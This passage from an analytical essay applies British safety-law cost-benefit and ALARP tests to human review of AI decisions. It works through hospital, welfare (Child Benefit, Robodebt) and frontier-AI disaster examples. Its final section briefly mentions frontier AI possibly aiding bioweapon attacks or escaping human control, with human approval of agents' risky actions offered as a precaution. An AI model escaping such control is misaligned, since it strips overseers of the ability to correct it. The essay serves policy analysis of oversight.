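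The factor may also fall, because HSE expects it to depend on how much risk people face. For each patient who is now safer, the yearly risk of dying from an AI error has dropped from 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 90,000. If the factor is linear in risk, it falls from 3.7 to 2.8, well below the new ratio of 6, and the hospital would not have to keep the reviews. If it rises by the same amount each time the risk doubles, it falls from 7.4 to 6.2, just above the ratio, and the hospital would still have to keep them.

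A real fall in the error rate fits the exceptions that regulators already allow, and is close to HSE's example of the substance that turned out to be less toxic. But it is hard to show that the fall is real. If reviewers corrected 60 errors last year and 30 this year, the system may be making half as many mistakes, or the reviewers may be missing more of them. Ending review would lose about 30 corrections a year in either case, but if the reviewers have become careless, the hospital could prevent more deaths by reviewing properly.

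An organisation could even create its own justification for removing reviewers. If it gave each reviewer twice as many cases, and the detection rate fell from 60% to 20%, the benefit of each review would fall by two-thirds. Unless the cost of each review fell as much, the reviews would look like worse value. The regulator should base the calculation on the detection rate that reviewers could achieve with reasonable workloads, not on the rate after the organisation has let the work deteriorate.

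A second AI model raises a similar issue. In the earlier example, it corrected 70% of errors for £1 a case, while human reviewers corrected 60% for £80. Replacing the reviewers with the model would leave 30 uncorrected errors among the safer patients instead of 40. Using both would leave 12, but the human reviews would then cost ten times their benefit. Oil & Gas UK accepts this kind of reasoning when an operator chooses between precautions, because a cheap measure may mean that an expensive one is no longer reasonably practicable.

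### When competitors drop review

Suppose instead that the AI system hasn't improved, but ten hospitals use it and all of them review every case. One stops reviewing its lower-risk patients and lowers its price, and the others follow. Together they save £72 million a year and expect 12 more deaths. The last hospital to keep its reviewers can then argue that it is doing more than good practice requires, although nobody has learned anything new about safety.

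How easily this could happen depends on where the standard comes from. ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court, with Approved Codes of Practice first and unwritten but well-established practice last. An unwritten custom of reviewing every case would disappear as hospitals abandoned it, whereas a written code would remain until somebody openly changed it.

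Two of HSE's rules offer some protection. A universal practice isn't necessarily good enough, and a hospital can't use the excuse that cheaper rivals have left it short of money. But ONR expects good practice to change, for reasons that include new knowledge, new technology, new laws and changes in which precautions people find acceptable. ONR doesn't list pressure on prices, but if every hospital stopped reviewing, a defendant might present that as a change in what people find acceptable.

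A defendant could also cite *Baker*, in which the Supreme Court's majority judged employers by the standards of their time. But the standard in that case was an official code, not a habit that competitors had recently adopted. A hospital that used to review every case also has records of the errors its staff caught. Under Australian rail law, a dutyholder's duty depends on what it actually knows as well as what others in its industry should know. If a British court took the same view, those records would make it hard for the hospital to rely on its competitors' behaviour.

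Competitors' experience should count if they measured the results. A single hospital's report that it stopped reviewing and saw no resulting deaths is poor evidence. Without review, the AI system would be expected to cause two deaths a year among 90,000 lower-risk patients, but there is about a one in seven chance that it would cause none in a given year. Many of the deaths it did cause would look like deaths from the patient's illness. Ten hospitals that pooled their error counts could learn much more.

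### What to require before review stops

ONRSR expects a comprehensive risk assessment before anyone removes a precaution. A regulator could first ask the organisation to consider a smaller cut, since ONR expects dutyholders to consider partial options. Suppose 30,000 of the hospital's 90,000 safer patients account for 60 of the 100 errors. At a factor of 2, the results differ between those 30,000 patients and the other 60,000.

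| Patients | Yearly cost of review | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented | May the hospital stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 with 60 errors | £2.4 million | 0.72 | £3.3 million | No |
| 60,000 with 40 errors | £4.8 million | 0.48 | £10 million | Yes |
| All 90,000 together | £7.2 million | 1.2 | £6 million | Yes |

Treating the 90,000 as one group would hide 30,000 reviews that the test requires.

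The regulator could then ask for an audit while full review continues. Independent staff would recheck a random sample of the decisions reviewers had approved, to measure how many errors they miss. This adds no risk for patients, and it shows whether the AI system has improved or the reviewing has got worse. The hospital would also write down in advance what results would justify stopping the review.

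If the results were good enough, the hospital could begin a trial period in which staff reviewed only a random sample of the 60,000 safest patients. The sample has to be random because the AI system can't reliably identify its own mistakes. It also has to be fairly large. If staff reviewed 13,500 of these patients a year, at a cost of £1.08 million, they would correct five or six mistakes at the expected error rate and about eleven if that rate doubled.

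If the hospital treated ten or more corrections as a warning, it would get a false alarm about one year in twenty, but it would have only about a 64% chance of noticing a doubling. Reviewing 30,000 patients and setting the warning at 19 corrections would raise that chance to about 87% and cost £2.4 million.

Even the larger sample would save half of the £4.8 million the hospital spends reviewing these patients. It would also keep some experienced reviewers in work, so the hospital could restore full review quickly after a warning.

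Permission to stop reviewing could lapse whenever the supplier changes the AI system or the hospital starts using it on a different kind of patient. The trial evidence would no longer apply, and the hospital would have to return to full review until it had new evidence.

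## Can the tests cover harms other than death?

Most consequential AI decisions don't put lives at risk. They concern benefits, credit, jobs, visas or liberty, and a person harmed by an error loses money, time or freedom. The rule for setting a review floor can still apply, because H, the harm from an uncorrected error, can include any harm that has a money value. British officials publish several such values, though they designed none of them for AI decisions.

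### Injury, health and wellbeing

HSE estimates that an injury that keeps a worker off work for seven days or more costs society £45,600 in 2025 prices. Of this, £28,300 is the human cost, an estimate of lost quality of life, and £17,300 is financial. An injury with a shorter absence costs £1,300. At these values, one death is equivalent to 50 of the longer-absence injuries. The figures are better suited to an AI system that plans machine maintenance than to one that refuses loans, and HSE tells users to check whether its categories fit the harm they are valuing.

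QALYs also cover harm to health short of death. A year in poor health counts as a fraction of a QALY, down to 0 for a state as bad as death. If an AI system wrongly refuses a treatment and the patient spends six months at 0.7 instead of 0.9, the loss is 0.1 QALYs. Government appraisals value a QALY at £70,000, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025), so this error does £7,000 of harm. The second reader in breast screening would just pass at a factor of 1 with this value, but narrowly failed with the older Treasury figure of £60,000.

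The QALY value comes from surveys about health, and many wrong decisions make nobody ill. A refused visa can keep a family apart for a year with no loss of QALYs. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) offers a broader measure, based on how satisfied people say they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. A fall of one point for one person for one year is a loss of one "WELLBY", or wellbeing year. Analysts estimate the effect of an event by comparing the life satisfaction of, say, people with and without jobs, holding other differences constant, rather than by asking people how much the event affected them.

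The Treasury chose £13,000 as the central value of a WELLBY. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the low value of £10,000 is based on the value of a QALY, and the high value of £16,000 on research into how much extra income raises life satisfaction. The low value is a seventh of the £70,000 QALY value, which treats a year of full health as worth seven points of life satisfaction. Inflation and growth have since raised the central value to £15,920 in 2024 prices, according to the Centre for Economic Performance's *CEP briefing children's wellbeing*. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the government would update the wellbeing guidance, the Chancellor referred to the 2021 document and to February's revision of the Treasury's general appraisal manual (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

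### Wrongful detention

English courts put a money value on lost liberty when they award damages. In *Thompson v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1997), the Court of Appeal suggested about £500 for the first hour of wrongful imprisonment and £3,000 for the first 24 hours, with a falling rate after that. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so those amounts would be about £1,000 and £6,000 today. A separate government scheme compensates some people who went to prison for crimes they didn't commit. Ministers announced a 30% increase in 2025, which raised the maximum payment to £1.3 million for people who spent ten years or more in prison and £650,000 for the rest.

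These awards are far higher than the wellbeing values imply. At £15,920 per point per year, a one-day fall in life satisfaction from 10 to 0 would be valued at £436. Using QALYs, a day as bad as death would be valued at £192. Lasting distress could explain part of the gap, since losing one point of life satisfaction for four and a half months is also valued at £6,000. But English law treats wrongful detention as a wrong even if the detainee suffers no other harm, so part of the award is for the loss of liberty itself.

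An organisation whose AI system helps decide who stays in custody should therefore not use the wellbeing value alone. The court award is a more sensible starting point, though it has a different purpose. Courts compensate a known person after a proven wrong, whereas the official values are for small risks spread over a population. For this reason, HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) warns against using its values to settle compensation claims.

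### A suspended welfare payment

A recent British case provides most of the figures needed for a calculation about welfare. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit of £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child. In 2025 it used travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad, and suspended 23,794 payments. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that 14,156 of these claimants, or 59%, turned out to be eligible or had tax records that showed they were still working in Britain.

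HMRC didn't use AI for this. Software matched the records and staff suspended each payment by hand, but an AI system could easily make the same kind of mistakes with the same data. The records listed people who had booked a flight and not taken it, and they missed the return trips of people who flew out and came home by ferry. Families in Northern Ireland who returned through Dublin looked as if they had never come back.

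In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff first checked each claimant's tax records for signs of a job in Britain. HMRC dropped this check before the full launch because it only had temporary staff, who lacked the experience to do it. When the complaints arrived, HMRC trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version, which cleared 5,327 people. That is 38% of the eligible claimants, compared with 27% in the pilot. The 38% can serve as the detection rate.

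The other inputs are assumptions. Suppose a wrongly suspended family goes two months without the money, and that the parent's life satisfaction is 0.2 points lower during that time. (Losing a job has one of the largest known effects on wellbeing, so losing a smaller payment for a while should count for much less.) The harm is

H = 0.2 × 2/12 × £15,920 = about £531.

If the check never clears anyone who is ineligible, the break-even cost with a disproportion factor of 1 is

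0.59 × 0.38 × £531 = about £119.

A 15-minute check by staff at £40 an hour costs £10, so HMRC should have kept it. The next table shows how much the result depends on the inputs.

| Change to the inputs | Break-even cost, F = 1 | Break-even cost, F = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | £119 | £357 |
| Detection rate of 27%, as in the pilot | £85 | £254 |
| Six months without the payment | £357 | £1,071 |
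| Wellbeing loss of 0.05 points | £30 | £89 |
| Only 2% of suspensions are wrong | £4 | £12 |
| Only 2% are wrong, and the loss is 0.05 points | £1 | £3 |

If a system is as inaccurate as HMRC's, the £10 check passes on any reasonable estimate of the wellbeing loss. With an accurate system, whether it passes can depend on the disproportion factor. Safety law offers little help in choosing that factor, because HSE ties it to a person's yearly risk of death and there is no equivalent scale for a lost benefit.

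The calculation is much more sensitive to wrongly cleared claimants. HMRC estimated that stopping about 9,500 ineligible claims would save £60 million, or about £6,300 each. If the check wrongly cleared one case in 50, the loss would be £126 per case checked, more than the £119 benefit. This is a realistic possibility, because HMRC admits that the simpler check erred in claimants' favour. The £126 figure may overstate the loss, since HMRC could still catch some of these claimants later.

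Whether to count that £6,300 depends on an accounting rule. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the general manual for appraising public spending, treats an accidental overpayment as a transfer. The government loses a pound and the claimant gains one, so society is no poorer. Money lost to fraud counts as a real cost, however, and officials must assume fraud if they are in doubt. An underpayment to an honest family is also a transfer, so the money they lose is not counted as a cost. This is hard to defend when an agency is deciding how carefully to check before it stops somebody's payment, because the rule gives full weight to paying a fraudulent claim and almost none to wrongly withholding money from an honest claimant.

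HMRC also found a cheaper precaution. Since March 2026 it has written to claimants and given them a month to reply before suspending payments. If HMRC had done this in 2025, it would have paid about 9,000 ineligible claimants for an extra month. That would have cost roughly £1.8 million if each family had two children, and some of the money could have been recovered. On the assumptions above, the suspensions did £7.5 million of harm to eligible families, most of whom could have avoided it by answering a letter.

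### Whose losses count

Willingness to pay for a human check rises with income, as it does for safety. Suppose benefit claimants would pay £8 each for a human check and mortgage applicants would pay £80 each for an equally useful one. An analyst who used these answers would conclude that it is worth spending ten times as much per check on the mortgage applicants, even if a mistake would hurt the claimants more.

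The Treasury's wellbeing value largely avoids this problem, because a point of life satisfaction counts the same whoever loses it. The measured harm may even be greater for people on low incomes, because extra money affects their wellbeing more. An organisation that replaced the official value with a survey of its own users would lose this protection.

For effects on income, *The Green Book* also allows distributional weights. Its current formula for a group's weight is

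(median income in the population ÷ median income in the group)^1.3.

A household with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5. If the government wrongly withholds two months of Child Benefit for two children (£390) from it and never repays the money, the unweighted loss to society is zero. With the weight, the household's loss counts as £960 and the government's gain as £390, a net loss of £570. The net loss would be £390 with an exponent of 1 and about £710 with an exponent of 1.5. Adding the net loss to the wellbeing loss would count the effect of having less money twice, because the wellbeing loss already includes it.

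Weights don't solve the problem of errors that fall on particular groups. HMRC knew beforehand that women, ethnic minorities and foreign nationals were over-represented among Child Benefit claimants. It sent a form with 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot, to everybody who had travelled to a European Economic Area country. It later couldn't say how many people had received the form. An organisation without such figures can't calculate a separate review floor for the group with the most errors, so it should collect them before it starts.

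### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much such a calculation can miss. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight while claiming. The government demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

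The method had no legal basis. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

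Under the British accounting rule, the A$751 million would count as a transfer, so its harm to society would be zero even if the government had kept the money. Analysts could include some of the missing harms if they had data on them. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. If one wrong demand in 100,000 led to a suicide, HSE's value for a death would add about £23 to the average harm from a wrong demand. But an analyst who started from lost income might never think to look for deaths.

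Being treated as a cheat is also a harm, and it can outlast the loss of money. It happened again in the Child Benefit case, where parents were accused of fraud after short trips abroad (The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*). Another family lost its payments over a journey it had abandoned when a child had a seizure (The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*). A wellbeing survey could in principle detect the distress, but would be less likely to detect the damage to other people's trust in the benefits system.

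The formula also assumes that a reviewer could notice an error in a single case. If Robodebt's reviewers had been told to apply the averaging method, they would have approved almost every demand, because the arithmetic was correct. The detection rate would have been close to zero however many people the government hired, and preventing the harm would have required someone with the authority to question the method.

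Compensation is a poor substitute for estimating these harms. By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, which averages 23p across all 14,156 claimants. In Australia, total compensation rose fivefold between 2021 and 2025, after the Royal Commission received evidence about what officials had known, although the claimants' losses during the scheme had not changed.

### The objection from rights

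Many people would reject the calculation even with better data. They would argue that the state can't excuse withholding a benefit from someone entitled to it by showing that a check would have cost more than the claimant's distress was worth. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over arguments about the general welfare. A disproportion factor doesn't meet this objection, because with a factor of 10 the state may still leave an error uncorrected if correcting it would cost 11 times what the correction is worth.

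A related argument is that a hearing has value even if it doesn't change the decision. The UK Supreme Court accepted a version of this in *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), a case about prisoners who wanted to put their case for release in person. Lord Reed said that one reason for a fair procedure is that it leads to better decisions. He added that people feel a sense of injustice when nobody listens to them, and that the procedure should show respect for those whose rights are at stake. The court told the Parole Board not to refuse hearings to save time, trouble and expense, which are almost exactly the sacrifices that a mine owner may weigh against the risk of a death under *Edwards*.

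The usual reply is that every agency has a finite budget, so it puts a price on hearings even if it doesn't say so. If an agency pays for 10,000 hearings at £50 each and turns down the next request, it has decided that another hearing is worth less than whatever else £50 could buy. The price is harder to check when the agency doesn't state it. Agencies that never calculate it may spend £500 on one claimant and nothing on another with a stronger case.

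The US Supreme Court has openly made this comparison for welfare. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it required a hearing before a state could stop payments to people on public assistance, who might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the chance of error, how far an extra safeguard would reduce that chance, and the cost to the government. These correspond closely to H, q, d and c, though the court put no money value on them.

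The reply is right that trade-offs are unavoidable, since no procedure catches every error and money for hearings could otherwise go to claimants. But a budget shows only what an agency chose to spend, which may be too little. An agency can also make fewer decisions. When HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks in 2026, it opened 50 cases a week, down from a peak of more than 5,000, so that a separate team could check how staff had handled every one. Savings came more slowly, but HMRC didn't have to ration the team's checks among the people it investigated.

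The argument about hearings applies only to a person who can put their case to someone with the power to change the decision. It does not support having a reviewer silently approve a file, since the claimant may not know that the reviewer exists. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves decisions instead of being a formality. That test is too narrow for a hearing, which could be worthwhile without improving the decision, but it is fair for most of the review that organisations carry out without involving the claimant.

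*The Green Book* describes a technique that can account for the value of being heard without inventing a figure for it. Analysts work out how large an unpriced benefit would have to be to justify the cost, and then ask whether that is plausible. If a hearing costs £30 and prevents £12 worth of harm on average, being heard would have to be worth at least £18 to the claimant. Most people would probably accept that if the decision was about a family's main income, but fewer would if it was about a late refund of a parking fee.

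### A minimum for everyone, then a calculation

A sensible compromise is to guarantee everyone a minimum as a right and use cost-benefit analysis for anything above it. For welfare, the minimum might be notice with reasons before the payment stops, time to respond, and a conversation on request with someone who can reverse the decision. The tolerability framework in safety law is similar in that it sets a limit on the risk to each individual, and cost matters mainly below that limit.

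The minimum need not be expensive. Telephone hearings at £25 each for all 23,794 people whose payments were suspended would have cost HMRC about £600,000, or 1% of the savings it expected. It handled more than 22,500 calls anyway.

The minimum also reduces the benefit of further checks. If claimants keep their money while they reply, an eligible claimant suffers perhaps a month of worry and paperwork. At 0.1 points, that harm is valued at £133 instead of £531. The break-even cost of checking tax records first would fall from £119 to £30, so a £10 check would still be required at a disproportion factor of 1. If only 2% of the notices were wrong, the break-even cost would fall to £1 and the agency could skip the check, though every claimant would still get the notice and the chance to reply.

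Cost has to play some part in setting the minimum, because somebody has to decide whether a hearing means ten minutes on the telephone or a morning before a tribunal. But the compromise doesn't let an agency give less than the minimum to people whose claims are small or whose cases look hopeless. An agency that couldn't afford to give everyone the minimum would have to stop fewer payments.

A hearing on request does little for people who don't answer letters. During its pilot, HMRC invited claimants to telephone interviews, but it dropped the interviews because so few people took part. It ended payments to those who didn't respond. Some had no doubt left the country, but others may have been ill, unable to read the letter or afraid of it. An agency that has met the minimum should therefore spend any extra money first on reviewing the cases of people who haven't replied.

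## Do the tests work for rare disasters with unknown probabilities?

The hospital and Child Benefit calculations start from a measurable error rate, but nobody can measure the rate of a disaster that has never happened. Some researchers worry that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, could help terrorists make a biological weapon or escape human control. Either event might kill thousands of people or far more, and estimates of its probability are mostly guesswork. Human review could still be one of the precautions. For example, staff might check suspicious requests about viruses or approve an AI agent's riskier actions before it takes them.

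### Limits on accidents with many victims

Regulators assess the societal risk of accidents with many victims separately from the risk to each individual. Their main tool is the FN curve, which Goose's formula also uses. To draw one, an analyst estimates how often each possible accident would occur and how many people it would kill, then, for each number N, adds up the frequencies of all accidents that would kill N or more people.

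Suppose a chemical works could have an accident that kills 60 people once in 10,000 years, and another that kills 300 once in 50,000 years. The chance of an accident that kills 50 or more is 1/10,000 + 1/50,000, or about 1 in 8,300 a year. That is below HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for a major industrial site.

The limit comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on a political judgement about one place. HSE warned in 2001 that it might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

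To extend the limit to larger accidents, a regulator must decide how much extra weight to give them. With no extra weight, the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly may happen a tenth as often and the average number of deaths a year stays the same. Extra weight makes the limit fall faster. The table extends HSE's figure with and without extra weight.

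| Deaths in one accident | Limit with no extra weight | Limit if ten times the deaths must be 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2 million a year |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 2 trillion a year |

These limits can require precautions that a cost-benefit test would not justify. An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. At £2 million per death, preventing it is worth £20,000 a year, or £200,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. At many sites, any serious precaution would cost more than that.

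### From a million deaths to eight billion

Suppose an activity has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people, which is one expected death a year. At a VPF of £2 million, even with a disproportion factor of 10, the operator would never have to spend more than £20 million a year to remove the risk. Yet the risk is 100 times higher than the more lenient limit in the table. Within the British framework, that limit would rule the activity out, but the cost test would let it continue if making it safe cost £21 million a year. HSE didn't design its limit for such an activity, but the conflict shows that a count of expected deaths leaves out much of what regulators fear about disasters.

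If the same one-in-a-million chance applied to the deaths of all eight billion people on Earth, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, worth £16 billion, or £2 a person. This figure is unsound, although it looks affordable. The size of the risk is not the reason, because each person's own chance of death is only one in a million, which is about right for the VPF.

The British value reflects what people in Britain would pay, and world output per head is about a quarter of Britain's. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, the £16 billion falls to about £4 billion. The survey respondents were also thinking about their own deaths in a world that would carry on without them. Nobody asked what they would pay to prevent everyone from dying at once, including their children and friends. The right figure could therefore be much higher, and the survey gives no way to work it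 out.

The calculation becomes less realistic as the probability rises, because people can't pay more than they own. At a 1% yearly chance, the same method gives prevention a value of £20,000 per person each year, nearly twice the world's output per head. If the disaster were certain, the total would be £16 quadrillion, well over a century of world output.

Lawyers have argued about this arithmetic for particle accelerators, which a few critics feared could destroy the planet. The American judge Richard Posner suggested valuing each life at only $50,000 for such a remote risk, because he thought people might want proportionately less compensation as a risk becomes tiny. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) rejects that adjustment and restores a standard $5 million, arguing that the value of a life doesn't depend on the probability of losing it. For eight billion people, the two values give losses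 of $400 trillion and $40 quadrillion.

Neither side is convincing. The VSL is a rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, so it can vary with the size of the risk. But Posner's adjustment was a conjecture, and the scope insensitivity in the British surveys suggests the opposite, a higher value per life for smaller risk reductions.

### A model with a budget

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, addresses the affordability problem. He starts from the usual American figure of $10 million per life, at which avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He then builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The more they spend on safety, the less they have left to live on and the more giving up each further dollar lowers their welfare, so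 the best level of spending in the model never exceeds their income.

His central case has a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. He places no value on future generations. The table shows how the best level of spending changes with the risk. The last row comes from solving his equation for a 10% risk, and the others are his own results.

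| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | Share of GDP worth spending each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | About 40% |

If the risk is 0.1%, even the first dollar spent buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 0.24%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but no experiment could show that the true figure is 5% rather than 0.1%.

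He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. He takes this as support for spending a lot, and told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that a 1% probability is enough to justify economically large action. That is a reasonable conclusion for a government that has to choose one budget under uncertainty. It is much less useful for setting a legal minimum, because a company that wanted to spend nothing could defend its choice with inputs from within his ranges. The model also covers society's total spending on AI safety and does not estimate how much of it should go to human reviewers.

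### Numerical limits for frontier AI

A limit on the risk itself would avoid putting a price on lives. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses how AI companies could use one. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. In American aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold, by contrast, is an ability, such as giving a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, that requires the company to add safeguards once an AI system has it.

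Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle because they concern the harm itself. They could make a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and stop it from deciding what risk is acceptable only after it has seen the estimate. But companies can test capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate risks. The paper therefore recommends three steps:

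1. The company sets a risk threshold.
2. It models how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and works out which capabilities would take the risk over the threshold.
3. It uses those capabilities as the main trigger for safeguards.

At each stage, Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to inform the decision without determining it. If an estimate crossed the threshold, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This is sensible, but the second step doesn't remove the uncertainty. If the model of how harm happens is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the capability threshold will be wrong too, even though the company can measure the capability precisely.

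Companies have made little progress on the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework a score of 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework describes severe harm as death or injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it gives no probability for any specific risk, so an inspector couldn't tell whether a 1 in 100 chance of such harm would be too high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that new safety practices for frontier AI often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it.

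### Does ALARP help when the harm seems infinite?

Some AI companies have adopted the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The idea dates from British nuclear regulation in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that it is difficult to apply to frontier AI because risk assessments combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If there is even a negligible chance that a system will cause human extinction, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a company may deploy the system once the cost of reducing the risk further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

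The formula for the test doesn't support this. A company may refuse a precaution only if

C > F × (reduction in probability) × (severity).

If the severity is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any reduction in probability, however small. No finite cost can exceed it, so the company would have to take every precaution, including never deploying the system. The test also couldn't rank precautions, because halving the risk and cutting it by a trillionth would both have an infinite benefit.

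If a loss is treated as infinite, ALARP can give an answer only after someone replaces infinity with a finite number, and the answer then depends on that number. Extinction would be an enormous loss, but Jones's model shows that it can be treated as finite.

On a more charitable reading, Feakins and colleagues mean the everyday version of ALARP, in which a company follows good practice and then asks what more it could reasonably do. This version needs no multiplication. Nobody can measure the whole risk, so the company considers the next precaution, which it can at least describe. Much of their paper recommends this kind of work, with evidence from a system's design through to its retirement.

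But the everyday version relies on established standards, which they acknowledge frontier AI doesn't yet have. It also leaves the decision to the "risk owner", which here would be a company accepting a risk on behalf of everybody else. ALARP also applies only to risks below the unacceptable level. HSE wrote in 2001 that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. Human extinction would be the clearest example. On that view, the British framework would lead to a ban, and the ALARP test would not apply.

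### When the estimate could be wrong a thousandfold

Less extreme disasters have a finite cost, but the test still needs a probability. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how often terrorists will use an AI system to carry out a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. The analyst might assume, to use invented figures, that 10 groups a year will try, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon, and that a weapon has a 1 in 10 chance of killing that many. Multiplying these gives 0.001 attacks a year, or one every 1,000 years.

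If each of the three estimates could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from one attack in a million years to one a year. Koessler and colleagues mention asking separate experts to estimate each step of an attack, which makes the result harder to manipulate but doesn't make the estimates any less uncertain.

Suppose the company could prevent half of the attacks by paying staff to review suspicious requests. At £2 million per death, each attack does £2 billion of harm.

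| Expected attacks without review | Yearly benefit of review | Most the company must spend at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million years | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| One in 1,000 years | £1 million | £10 million |
| One a year | £1 billion | £10 billion |

If each review costs £20, the yearly benefit would justify anything from 50 reviews to 50 million. The disproportion factor hardly matters, because raising it from 1 to 10 changes the answer tenfold, while the range of possible probabilities changes it a millionfold. A range this wide can't set a minimum level of review, because a company could comply with almost no reviewers or be in breach with thousands, depending on which expert the court believed.

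An economist might treat the probability like an uncertain detection rate and average the possible values, but that average depends mostly on the highest estimate. Here that is one attack a year, which is hard to believe because no terrorist group has ever carried out a biological attack on this scale. Giving it a 1% chance of being right still adds £10 million a year to the expected benefit. A 0.1% chance adds £1 million, and nobody has evidence that could separate the two chances.

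It is more useful to calculate how likely the disaster must be for a precaution to pass. A £500,000 review programme passes at a factor of 10 if the company can expect at least one attack in 20,000 years. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, the company would have to prove that the programme was not reasonably practicable, and it would struggle to show that attacks were rarer than one in 20,000 years. HSE doesn't accept a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence that the risk is absent.

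This reasoning sets no clear limit on spending. A £50 million programme would pass if attacks were likely at least once in 200 years, and the company might be unable to disprove that either. The reversed burden of proof can justify a cheap programme that most people would support anyway, but it would also make the company pay for an expensive one just because experts don't know how likely attacks are.

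### Fixed limits

A regulator could drop the cost-benefit test and set a maximum probability for each size of disaster. It would no longer need a VPF or a disproportion factor, but it would still need an estimate of the probability. If the limit were one attack in 100,000 years, the estimates in the example above would range from a tenth of the limit to 100,000 times the limit. The company would have a strong incentive to produce an estimate below the limit, and the regulator would need enough expertise to check it.

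The choice of limit is also disputed. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, British guidance on transporting dangerous substances treats a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. Swiss guidance for fixed installations and tunnels sets the limit at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times lower.

The limit must also cover the right set of risks. American regulators once allowed a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. If an AI regulator set a separate limit for every new model without considering the total risk, companies could increase it by releasing more models. But a strict limit could block a safe and valuable system whose maker couldn't prove that it was safe.

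### Precaution until there is evidence

HSE has a procedure for applying the precautionary principle to hazards whose likelihood nobody can estimate. Officials can start it once there is a plausible explanation of how serious harm would happen, even if nobody has been harmed yet. They then construct a credible scenario and, where the likelihood is very uncertain, assume that the event will happen. For example, they may treat a suspected carcinogen as a known one.

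For an AI system that might help with biological weapons, this could mean assuming it can until tests show otherwise. The company might have staff review every request in the dangerous category, or limit access to users whose identity it has checked. Such precautions are cheaper before a system is widely used. HSE makes a similar point about housing near chemical plants, where refusing permission for new homes costs much less than making existing ones safer.

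The main drawback of waiting is that people go without the benefits in the meantime, and economists disagree about how large that loss is for advanced AI. Jones found in earlier work that if AI also lengthened people's lives, it could be worth accepting fairly large risks to get it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero, a planner acting for humanity might prefer not to develop AI that could replace all human labour. They say this changes only if extra wealth can keep improving people's lives without limit.

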